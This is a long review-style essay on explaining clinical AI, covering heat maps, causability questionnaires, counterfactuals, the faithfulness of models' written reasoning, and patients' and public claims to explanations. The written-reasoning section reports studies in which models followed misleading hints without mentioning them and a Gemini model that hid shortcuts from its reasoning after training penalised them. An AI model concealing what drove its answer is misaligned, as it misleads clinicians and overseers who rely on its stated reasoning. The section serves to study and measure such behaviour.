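| A printout of every calculation in the network | Yes | No, it describes only the software | No, she can't follow it |
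| "The lower right lung is inflamed" | No | Yes | No, it makes her trust a faulty model |
| "The marker in the corner raised the score" | Yes | No, the marker didn't make anyone ill | Yes, she ignores the result and examines the X-ray herself |

The statement about the lung is the most dangerous of these. The doctor can confirm it on the X-ray, so she will probably assume the model found the inflammation too. She may then believe the model when the same marker appears beside healthy lungs.

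An explanation can be calculated correctly and still mislead. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, three physicians rated explanations of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model is a logistic regression, so anyone can follow it. To explain a prediction, the software multiplied each of the patient's measurements by its weight in the model. Blood sodium is about 140 in nearly everyone, so the product was always large, and the software listed sodium as raising almost every patient's risk, whatever the level. With an invented weight of 0.02, a patient with a sodium of 138 would get 0.02 × 138 = 2.76, which looks alarming. Compared with an average patient at 140, the contribution is 0.02 × (138 − 140) = −0.04, which is close to zero. Both figures follow from the model, but only the second shows whether this patient's sodium is unusual, which is what the doctor wants to know.

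### A pathologist's reasons

The pathologist who explained a liver biopsy for Holzinger and colleagues in 2019 gave about a dozen reasons, several of which were normal findings. The liver had kept its usual architecture, its cells lay in regular plates one cell thick, and the inflammation had not spread beyond the areas around the vessels and bile ducts. These findings matter because cirrhosis or a tumour would have destroyed the architecture. He also noted that he could assess ten of these areas in the sample, which was just enough because he considers 10 to 15 ideal.

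A heat map can't easily convey reasons like these, because normal architecture extends across the whole slide and colouring it wouldn't show that it counts against cirrhosis.

Holzinger and colleagues also asked the pathologist how he approaches liver biopsies in general. He described examining the tissue with the naked eye, then at low and high magnification, and listed the features to check at each stage. A colleague could therefore repeat the examination and dispute a particular point, such as whether fat fills 30% of the tissue. The patient's answer about drinking would help confirm or undermine the conclusion that alcohol was responsible.

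This is still a post hoc explanation. The pathologist may have recognised the disease at a glance and put his reasons together afterwards, and nobody can rerun his diagnosis without the swollen cells to find out. His explanation is good because other people can check it against the liver and a colleague can use it. Holzinger et al. had in mind this kind of explanation between colleagues, as opposed to teaching or scientific theory.

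### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, turned causability into a short questionnaire, the System Causability Scale. They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, which dates from 1986. A user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is

SCS = (sum of the ten ratings) / 50.

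As an example, one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham tool, an older equation that estimates the ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. Its inputs are sex, age, two cholesterol measurements, smoking, blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure.

| Statement, in brief | Rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all the relevant known causes in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
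| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand them | 5 |
| They helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use them with what I already know | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
| Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| I received them promptly and efficiently | 5 |
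| **Total** | **43** |

The Framingham tool scores 43/50 = 0.86. The lowest possible total is 10, so even the worst explanation scores 0.2, a user who is neutral about everything gives 0.6, and 0.86 should not be read as 86%. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, the tool would score (43 − 10)/40, or about 0.83.

Adding up the ratings is also questionable, because they are ordinal. A 5 is higher than a 4, but as Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge, the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. If one doctor gives every statement a 4 and another gives five 5s and five 3s, both scores come to 0.8, but the doctors are equally satisfied only if the steps are equal.

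Despite its name, the scale gives little weight to causes. A user could strongly disagree that an explanation helped her understand causality, strongly agree with everything else, and give it 46/50 = 0.92, higher than the Framingham tool's score. The statements are also all favourable, so someone who ticks "strongly agree" for every statement without reading gives a perfect score. The older usability scale guards against this by alternating favourable and unfavourable statements.

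The most serious problem is that a false but persuasive explanation can score well. Suppose the pneumonia software's explanation for an asthma patient's low risk was that asthma drugs protect the lungs from infection. A doctor might find this clear, consistent and helpful about causes, although the death rate was actually low because asthma patients received intensive care. Even the Framingham tool's top mark for causality partly reflects what the doctor already knew, since a risk equation doesn't show which of its inputs are causes.

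Users' opinions can also differ from experts' judgements of the content. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five doctors and ten laypeople rate three chatbots' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The doctors saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople rated them all about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors considered those answers more accurate and complete. The panels were small, but the result suggests that a questionnaire for patients can't replace a check by experts.

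Other researchers have adopted the scale. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* applies some of its statements to an online tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* uses an adapted version as a starting point for interviews with experts who had worked with an AI agent. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* adds five questions for people who investigate deepfakes.

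Using a questionnaire doesn't validate it, so researchers would still have to show that people who give an explanation a high score also understand the causes better, for example by testing whether they can predict what a treatment would do. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* questions whether measuring causal understanding is enough to improve medical decisions, which often depend on the effects of different interventions. The scores are also hard to interpret. On the older scale, 68 out of 100 is known to be about average, but the causability scale was published with one doctor's ratings of one tool, so it is hard to say whether 0.86 is good.

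*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* offers a broader alternative, with 14 items covering an explanation's purpose, its clinical and decision-making qualities, and the model itself. Such a checklist makes it harder for evaluators to overlook an explanation's fidelity just because users like it.

This matters more now that language models can write a fluent justification for almost anything. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want AI to explain why a recommendation makes sense, whereas current methods explain how the algorithm decided. In their example, software recommends a change of dose and lists kidney function as +0.15 and blood pressure as −0.08. A nurse or doctor would rather have the medical reasoning. But a language model could write reasoning that sounds just as sensible for a wrong dose. Meske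 and colleagues recognise the danger of comprehensible but imperfect explanations, and say designers must find ways to keep explanations faithful and medically valid.

### How a heat map is made

Testing an explanation's fidelity requires some knowledge of how it was produced. The simplest heat map uses the gradient of the model's score. If S is the score for pneumonia and x is the brightness of a pixel, the software calculates ∂S/∂x, which is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It repeats this for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest effects.

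Grad-CAM, a popular method for X-rays, works with larger areas. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe it for a common type of network:

1. The network turns an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into a grid of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, which measure how strongly various learned features are present there.
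2. The software calculates how much the score for pneumonia depends on each feature, and uses this as the feature's weight.
3. In each cell, it multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results: M(u,v) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u,v), where A_k(u,v) is the strength of feature k in the cell at position (u,v) and w_k is its weight.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid over the X-ray and turns the numbers into colours.

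Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the image, so the map can't trace the edge of a small nodule. It also shows only where the evidence is. A bright patch over the heart could mean the network responded to an enlarged heart, a pacemaker or the contrast between the heart and the lung. In this type of network, the totals from the third step add up to the score for the disease, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore splits the score up by location and provides no independent evidence about whether the score is right.

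Different methods often produce different maps of the same image, as Plass and colleagues point out, and most users don't know which method made the map they see or what its limits are. An ambiguous map may then confirm what the user already believed.

### Scrambling the network

A heat map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the model learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network trained on photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, making a new heat map after each step. Once every layer was random, the network could no longer recognise anything, so a heat map that reflected its learning should have changed completely.

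The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed practically the same throughout. A developer could not use the guided methods' maps to debug a model, because a working model and a ruined one would produce nearly the same map.

Some methods were harder to judge by eye. Integrated gradients and a related method multiply a measure of each pixel's influence by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a blank image, so the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. Sodium kept appearing in the intensive care explanations for a similar reason, because its value was always large. The pixels' positive and negative contributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a person looking at the map would mostly have noticed the bird's outline.

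In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Some explanation methods still traced the shape of a handwritten digit in a way that would look sensible to an analyst.

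The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model. This resemblance is especially dangerous in medicine, because a map that traces the borders of the lungs looks as if the model used them.

Later work showed that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object and trained different models to identify different objects, such as a shape or a digit. A good map should highlight the object that determines the model's answer. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing the original test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, not that it represents them correctly, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

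### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Another approach is to compare an explanation with experts' judgments of where the disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heat-map methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well people do. The researchers measured how much each map overlapped with the reference outline and counted a hit when the map's brightest point fell inside it.

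Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. The network was excellent at recognising devices such as tubes and pacemakers (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time, so a model can be right about an image while its heat map highlights a different area.

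Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of such a miss is hard to determine. The heat map may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model used something other than the disease. If a model detects pneumonia from a metal marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker and will score a miss. A map that always highlighted the lungs would score better but hide the model's fault. Agreement with radiologists is therefore evidence that a map shows where the disease is, but only indirect evidence that it represents the model faithfully.

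Chapagai and colleagues combined several of these tests in November 2026. They trained two networks on the NIH's X-rays and also tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test because scrambling the top of either network produced an essentially unrelated map. But on 520 findings that radiologists had located, the brightest point on its map fell on the finding 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

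They also asked whether a strange-looking map could warn users that a particular result was wrong. For each map they calculated

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image the chest occupies).

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, E is 1.6, which was about typical for the better-performing network. An X-ray with much of its heat outside the chest has a low E and should raise suspicion.

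E hardly distinguished right results from wrong ones. Among the findings that the better network flagged on the NIH images, E had an AUC of 0.484, no better than chance, while the network's own confidence had 0.646. In Hanoi, E did better, at 0.618, but confidence was still ahead, at 0.685. Adding E to a warning system based on confidence and tuned on the NIH images never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding E made the warnings worse, because a map concentrated on the chest was a sign of a right result there but had been a slight sign of error on the NIH images.

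The difference matters for a hospital that wants to discard doubtful results. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the better network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42.1%, but keeping the half with the highest E reduced it to 50.3%.

Chapagai and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. When a model confidently reports a disease that isn't there, it has usually responded to something in the chest that looks like the disease, so the map highlights a plausible area. They tested only one way of summarising a map, and no radiologists looked at the maps, so a trained reader might get more from them. The results also don't contradict the audits that exposed shortcuts, where researchers looked for a pattern across many maps and then confirmed it by altering the images. But a sensible-looking map is very weak evidence that the model's result is correct.

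### Simple imitations and counterfactuals

LIME, which explains a black box by imitating it with a simple model, comes with its own measure of fidelity. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works. The software creates many altered versions, z, of the patient's data and runs the black box f on each. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

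Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs. The weight π(z) is larger for versions that closely resemble the patient, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. If the sum is small, the simple model imitates the black box well for patients like this one.

A model that closely imitates another model's results may still calculate them differently, as Rudin argued. LIME's explanations can also vary between runs, because they depend on which altered versions of the patient's data the software generates and how close those versions are to the original. A careful developer would run LIME several times and distrust any reason that appears only once.

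A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Chou and colleagues give the example of a bank's software that rejects a loan application and outputs the explanation that an income above $15,000 would have led to approval. Such explanations score well on fidelity almost automatically, since anyone can change the input and see whether the output changes.

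Explanations made by changing a model's inputs are much less reliable about patients than about the model. Suppose a model predicts a man's heart risk from his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. The software lowers his weight from 95 kg to 80 kg, changes nothing else, and his predicted risk drops from 8% to 7.5%. If he really lost 15 kg, his blood pressure and cholesterol would probably improve too, so his risk might fall to 6%. If he lost the weight because of an undiagnosed cancer, his health would be getting worse. The software correctly calculates how the model's prediction changes, but a person's weight rarely changes that much while everything else stays the same.

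The software would need to represent what affects the man's weight and what his weight affects to answer the question about the man himself. Ganguly and colleagues note that calculating counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, P(y_x|x′,y′), requires such a causal model. Chou and colleagues reviewed the counterfactual methods that work with any black box and concluded that these methods have no basis in causal theory. In their view, the major methods present spurious correlations as causes, and so can't give users causal understanding. This criticism is fair when counterfactuals are meant to explain a patient's condition, but not when they are meant to explain the model's output.

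### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out what determined the answer, even if it looks like the pathologist's explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful reasoning. The written reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, and it must be necessary, meaning that the model doesn't get the answer directly from the question without using the written reasoning.

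Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what caused its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, such as a claim that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint caused the change, because nothing else was different. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions with hints about the answer. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. It isn't surprising that models follow a blunt hint, because they learn to follow instructions. But a referral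 letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect, and a doctor who read the model's reasoning might see a purely medical argument that doesn't mention the letter.

Models differ widely in how often they mention the hints that changed their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young then tested 12 models with public weights on general and scientific questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training type and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The exact figures also depend on how the answers are classified, since three methods applied to the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

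How much a reader can learn about a model's reasoning also depends on which part of the output they see. Many models produce long reasoning that the user doesn't normally see, followed by a shorter visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the hidden reasoning but not in the visible answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. An auditor with access to the hidden reasoning would therefore discover far more than a patient or doctor who sees only the answer.

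Hidden reasoning can also be incomplete, and training can make it more so. Google reported in October 2026 that after it accidentally penalised a Gemini model for shortcuts described in its reasoning, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

Other experiments remove the reasons a model gave and check whether its answer changes. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question that a reasoning step relied on, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 medical exam questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, and found that 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited affected the answer.

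One example is a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely test result. It cited five concepts. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the small jaw and cleft palate from the question, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Three of the five concepts affected the answer, giving a score of 0.6. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, are conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what removing them involved.

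A concept can contribute to an answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer, so Bolla and colleagues go too far in treating all such concepts as rationalisations. Exam questions usually contain several clues that point to the same answer. If a patient has five signs of appendicitis, a good doctor will still diagnose it when one is removed, but that doesn't mean she ignored that sign when it was there. Removing clues one at a time can therefore make sound reasoning look like rationalisation.

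The same problem may explain why Bolla and colleagues found that the cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). A well-supported answer should survive the loss of one clue, whereas a model that is nearly guessing may change its answer after any alteration to the question. Consistent with this, models that gave the same answer every time also had lower scores. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Removing several clues at once, or replacing a clue with one that points to a different disease, would be a fairer test.

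Two of the models, MiniMax and MedGemma, chose the same answer 94% of the time, but only about 9% of the concepts they cited were the same. Two models that agree on a diagnosis may therefore give a doctor quite different reasons for it, and their agreement doesn't show that either set of reasons is right.

Written reasoning probably matters more on hard problems, where a model can't easily produce the answer without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning contributes to the answer. In Bolla's experiment, the concepts MiniMax cited mattered 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, though only 23 questions were hard.

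All the medical tests used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether an answer has changed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the method of Afolabi and colleagues as the closest thing available to a test of faithfulness in clinical reasoning, but finds no version for free text or for patients whose care continues over time. A treatment plan for a real patient may run to several paragraphs, and researchers would first have to decide which differences between two plans count as a changed answer.

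## Who still needs an explanation when no clinician reviews the result?

Suppose a family doctor refers a woman with a suspicious mole, and software labels a photograph of it benign and discharges her without a clinician's review. Eight months later, a surgeon removes a melanoma from the same spot. The software's result took effect without anyone having to understand it, but the woman might have wanted to know more before she went home. The dermatologist who treats her, whoever investigates the missed cancer, and the developers who have to prevent similar errors now have questions too.

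### When people owe each other reasons

People don't explain most of their decisions, and nobody expects them to. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, describe three conditions under which society usually does expect an explanation:

1. The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
2. It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, because someone could then compensate the victim or decide better next time.
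3. There is some reason to suspect a mistake. The decision-maker may have used bad information, the outcome may make no sense, or the decision-maker may gain from deciding badly.

All three are matters of degree. After a serious injury, people can reasonably ask for reasons even if their suspicion is slight. Explanations also take time, so a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors don't.

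Medical decisions nearly always meet the first condition and usually meet the second, so the third matters most. On this account, a fully automated service would have to be able to explain a result when something looked wrong, but it would not have to explain every result. A new system would have to give more explanations than one with years of good results, just as a junior doctor has to give more than a senior one.

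The third condition works badly for mistakes that nobody notices. The woman had no reason to suspect the all-clear until the melanoma grew, and she couldn't compare her result with those of people with similar moles. A dermatologist who read every result might have noticed the inconsistency. Without that review, the service has to look for mistakes by having experts recheck a random sample of results.

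Doshi-Velez and colleagues also say that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. They think AI systems can usually provide this, though it sometimes takes considerable resources, and that for now the law should expect about as much explanation from AI as from people.

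A service can often find out whether a factor affected a result even if nobody understands the model. If it has kept the photograph and the exact version of the software, an engineer can remove a pen mark from the image and run the case again. If the result changes, the pen mark helped cause the original result. Keeping these records for every patient takes much less work than explaining every result, but the service has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

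### Patients who have to consent

Some authors argue that patients can't give informed consent to AI-based care unless someone can explain how the AI reached its result. Blackman and Veerapen disagree, saying that consent requires understanding benefits and harms, and that patients routinely accept drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows.

They also argue that an explanation is not essential when AI recommends a treatment to a doctor. Either the doctor has other knowledge to judge the recommendation by and can give the patient her own reasons, or she has none and couldn't judge the AI's explanation anyway. They overlook doctors who know enough to recognise a bad reason but not enough to choose the treatment themselves. An oncologist may be unsure which of three drugs is best and still know that the patient's postcode shouldn't decide it. Under full automation, there is also no doctor to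 give reasons of her own.

The patient can still learn what matters most for consent. Before the woman's appointment, the hospital could tell her that software may discharge her, how often it misses cancer, whether the tests included enough people with her skin colour, and how to see a dermatologist instead. For DERM, the British skin cancer program, the figure is about three missed cancers in every 100. This information would help her more than a heat map of her mole, and the hospital has to write it only once.

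Buijsman cites a 2023 paper by Chan, who argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, Chan also says that an explanation can keep a patient from denying an upsetting diagnosis. But a patient diagnosed with a serious illness presumably wants to know about the illness, and a doctor who shows her the biopsy result can explain that without knowing how the software picked her out.

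### Patients who object

Buijsman uses "contestability" for what people can do after a decision they disagree with. A patient may object that the data were wrong, that something was missing, or that the reasoning was bad. She needs only the records to point out that the nurse photographed the wrong mole or that nobody asked about her mother's melanoma. Buijsman argues that she has to know the reasoning to challenge it. General information about a system's purpose, accuracy and biases would help her object to the hospital's use of the system, but not to her own result.

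Buijsman considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer to let people suggest a different decision rule, which could be tested against the system's own. He thinks this would be difficult with a black box because nobody knows exactly where it draws the line. Even if the alternative gave a patient the result she wanted, it would be unclear why that rule was better.

For many diagnoses, though, a second opinion is a better remedy than disputing the software's reasoning. The woman doesn't have to show that the software misjudged her mole if a dermatologist will examine it. The dermatologist can settle the question with a biopsy, whereas an appeal against a refused loan has no equivalent test. This works only if the woman knows that software discharged her and can easily get an appointment.

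Blackman and Veerapen reject black boxes that act alone because fairness and fundamental rights require that patients be able to question a decision and appeal against it. Much of this objection disappears, at least for diagnosis, if any patient can have a person decide their case from scratch.

The case for an explanation is more convincing when patients compete for treatment. Suppose software ranks a man twelfth for a donor kidney. A second doctor can confirm that he needs a transplant, but she can't say whether the 11 people ahead of him should rank higher. He needs to know the criteria and how they applied to him and the others. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedures demand explainability in such cases. A published points system would make the ranking explainable, and the hospital could give the detailed comparison only to patients who asked.

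Buijsman adds that people should be able to influence decisions about their own lives even when this doesn't improve the results. He draws on Kate Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy, which includes challenging past mistakes and planning for future decisions. If the man learns that he ranks low because he smokes, he can try to quit, but he wouldn't know to do this if the hospital told him only that he ranks twelfth.

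His own solution is to have people make the decisions that are likely to be contested. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score highly. Employees assess the rest without help from the AI, so everyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from a person. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and either could send a woman for more tests.

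The insurer's arrangement doesn't carry over well to medical all-clears. Someone whose claim is paid has nothing to complain about, but a patient wrongly told that she is healthy may be in danger. The skin cancer software also automates the result that looks favourable and leaves the rest to people, but the favourable result harmed the woman.

### The clinician who takes over

The dermatologist who treats the woman later mainly needs facts about her condition. The old photograph shows how much the mole has changed, which a heat map of the photograph would not. The record should also show clearly that software made the earlier decision, so that the dermatologist doesn't mistake it for a colleague's opinion.

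A doctor may still wonder what to make of a result that contradicts her own judgement. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen thinks a black box puts her in a "rationally irresolvable situation" when this happens. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already choose whether to follow clinical guidelines, and that about half of the recommendations in those guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is helpful, but a guideline can include the experts' reasoning, which a doctor can dispute. With a black box, she has to weigh its error rate against her own findings.

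When software adjusts a patient's treatment on its own, the next doctor to see the patient still needs an explanation. Suppose software has changed a man's blood pressure medicine six times, and he arrives in an emergency department after fainting. The doctor needs to see the doses, the readings and the reason for each change at once. If the log shows only that the software halved a dose in March, she can't tell whether he reacted badly to the higher dose or had a few low readings. She might raise the dose again and repeat the harm. Software that adjusts doses should therefore record a reason with every change, even if nobody reads most of them. This is easy for software that follows a clinician's written plan. The need for recorded reasons is also a good argument against using a black box to adjust doses.

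### Investigating a missed cancer

An investigator first has to find out what went wrong. The photograph may have been blurred, the software may have misread a good one, or the melanoma may not have been visible yet. Even without an explanation of the model, she can run the same photograph through the same version of the software and ask several dermatologists who do not know the outcome to assess it. If they also call the mole benign, the software probably did no worse than a person would have.

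Courts may not need an explanation either. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who expects courts to need technical explanations of why an AI system produced a harmful result. The same author, however, thinks court experts are more likely to need the model's parameters, its training and test records and the documents supporting its approval, and might have to audit the system themselves. Courts often have to decide whether the developers took reasonable care. American law applies strict liability to some defective products, which makes even that question irrelevant. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that the injured person can then recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer made its decisions.

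Compensating one patient doesn't help others with the same kind of mole, but an explanation of the model can save a lot of work in finding them. Suppose the software has discharged 9,000 people, and the investigator knows only that it missed one melanoma. The hospital may then have to recheck all 9,000 photographs. But if she finds that the software fails when hair covers the edge of a mole, the hospital can start with the 180 photographs (2%) that show this. She should also recheck a random sample of the others in case the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

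### Correcting mistakes over time

Buijsman argues on grounds of accountability that a more accurate black box could lead to worse results in the long run than a system that people can correct. An accuracy figure describes a system when it is introduced, but the system can improve over the following years as patients object to mistakes, someone works out why they happened, and the people responsible change it. If nobody can find out why a mistake happened, the next one is harder to prevent.

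Suppose a black box makes 50 mistakes a year among a hospital's 1,000 annual patients. An explainable system makes 60 in its first year, but its developers trace the causes and reduce the number by a fifth each year. It makes fewer mistakes than the black box from the second year on, and about 202 over five years, compared with 250. But developers can improve black boxes too. If retraining on new data reduced the black box's mistakes by a tenth each year, it would make about 205 over the same period, only about three more than the explainable system.

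The argument therefore depends on how much explanations speed up repairs, and Buijsman gives no measurements of this. He admits that the hope for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. He sees some promise in methods, such as those developed at Anthropic, that isolate the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour. Changing those parts changes what the network does, though not always as intended. He also accepts that if an opaque system gives better results despite these difficulties, his argument from outcomes provides no reason to reject it.

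Even if Buijsman is right, developers need the records of failed cases, enough similar cases that went well, and the time and tools to compare them, rather than an explanation with every result. Full automation makes the failures harder to collect, because no clinician is there to report an odd result. The hospital has to find out what later happened to patients the software cleared, for instance by looking them up in a cancer registry.

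### Learning about the disease

A researcher might notice that the missed melanoma belongs to an unusual group that grows quickly but looks harmless. She would want a causal explanation of the disease. An explanation of the model can at most suggest a hypothesis, which she would have to test on tissue or in patients.

Blackman and Veerapen consider scientific discovery irrelevant because clinical AI is mainly for patient care. They add that researchers can still learn from a black box by studying how its outputs vary with its inputs. They also quote London's warning that plausible mechanisms can mislead. The theories that led surgeons to remove the whole breast and doctors to give dopamine to protect the kidneys both proved wrong.

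A hospital shouldn't withhold an accurate test just because it teaches researchers nothing. But if software takes over a whole field of diagnosis, the loss of knowledge could eventually harm patients. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, heard this worry from members of the public. One German participant would have accepted a system that diagnosed better than doctors, but feared that knowledge of the disease "will get lost". Hospitals can reduce this danger by keeping images and outcomes for research, with patients' permission, and by paying some specialists to keep examining cases themselves.

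### What the public prefers

Many people prefer accuracy to explanation in medicine when they have to choose. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) is a study of two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population. Over five days, they questioned experts and discussed four uses of automated decisions, choosing between three imaginary systems for each use.

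| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Job applications | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors thought that an accurate diagnosis could save a stroke patient's life, and that doctors don't usually explain how they reach one. For job applications, they doubted there was a single best candidate and wanted unsuccessful applicants to learn how to improve. Some still asked who would be responsible for a wrong medical decision. One wrote that a transplant explanation was "only relevant for cases that go wrong and an enquiry is launched", which is close to the argument for explanations on demand.

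The difference between medical and other decisions may be partly due to the choice of witnesses. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from job applicants or defendants. The van der Veer team also told the jurors that explanation meant lower accuracy, which isn't true of every medical problem.

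Woodruff and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or the market research firm Ipsos, found more varied views. They held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants chose between systems that were 75%, 85% and 95% accurate. The most accurate system gave no explanation or, in a policing example, no right of appeal. A Finnish participant said that a good explanation is little consolation if you're already dead. Some participants saw no need for reasons if they wouldn't understand them, if the decision was obvious, if tests had shown that the system worked, or if they wouldn't ask a person for reasons in the same situation.

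Others said that 95% accuracy doesn't help someone in the remaining 5% who can't challenge the result. A few preferred a less accurate system for some decisions because people would trust it less, so an appeal would be more likely to succeed. Woodruff and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, because they changed the voting procedure between workshops.

A Danish survey seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between medical AI systems that differed in six features. They used these choices to calculate how much each feature mattered. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, explanation for 27.3% and performance for 6.6%.

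Performance mattered little to the Danes partly because every system they could choose was at least as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably have mattered more if some had been worse. But this can't fully explain why the Danes and the British jurors differed, since the jurors could also have chosen a system that matched experts and gave a partial explanation, and few did. The jurors had five days to discuss the lives that extra accuracy might save, while the Danes answered an online questionnaire that described the best systems only as "significantly better" than a doctor.

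People don't seem to want explanations less when AI acts alone. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 Americans how important it was that various AI systems be explainable. The median answer was 4 out of 5 both for systems that advised a person and for systems that decided on a person's behalf. In a later study, 1,344 Americans had to trade accuracy against explainability. They leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. That study used a scale from a completely accurate system that nobody could explain to a completely explainable one that was "not at all accurate". Few people would want the second, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would give up two or three percentage points of accuracy for an explanation.

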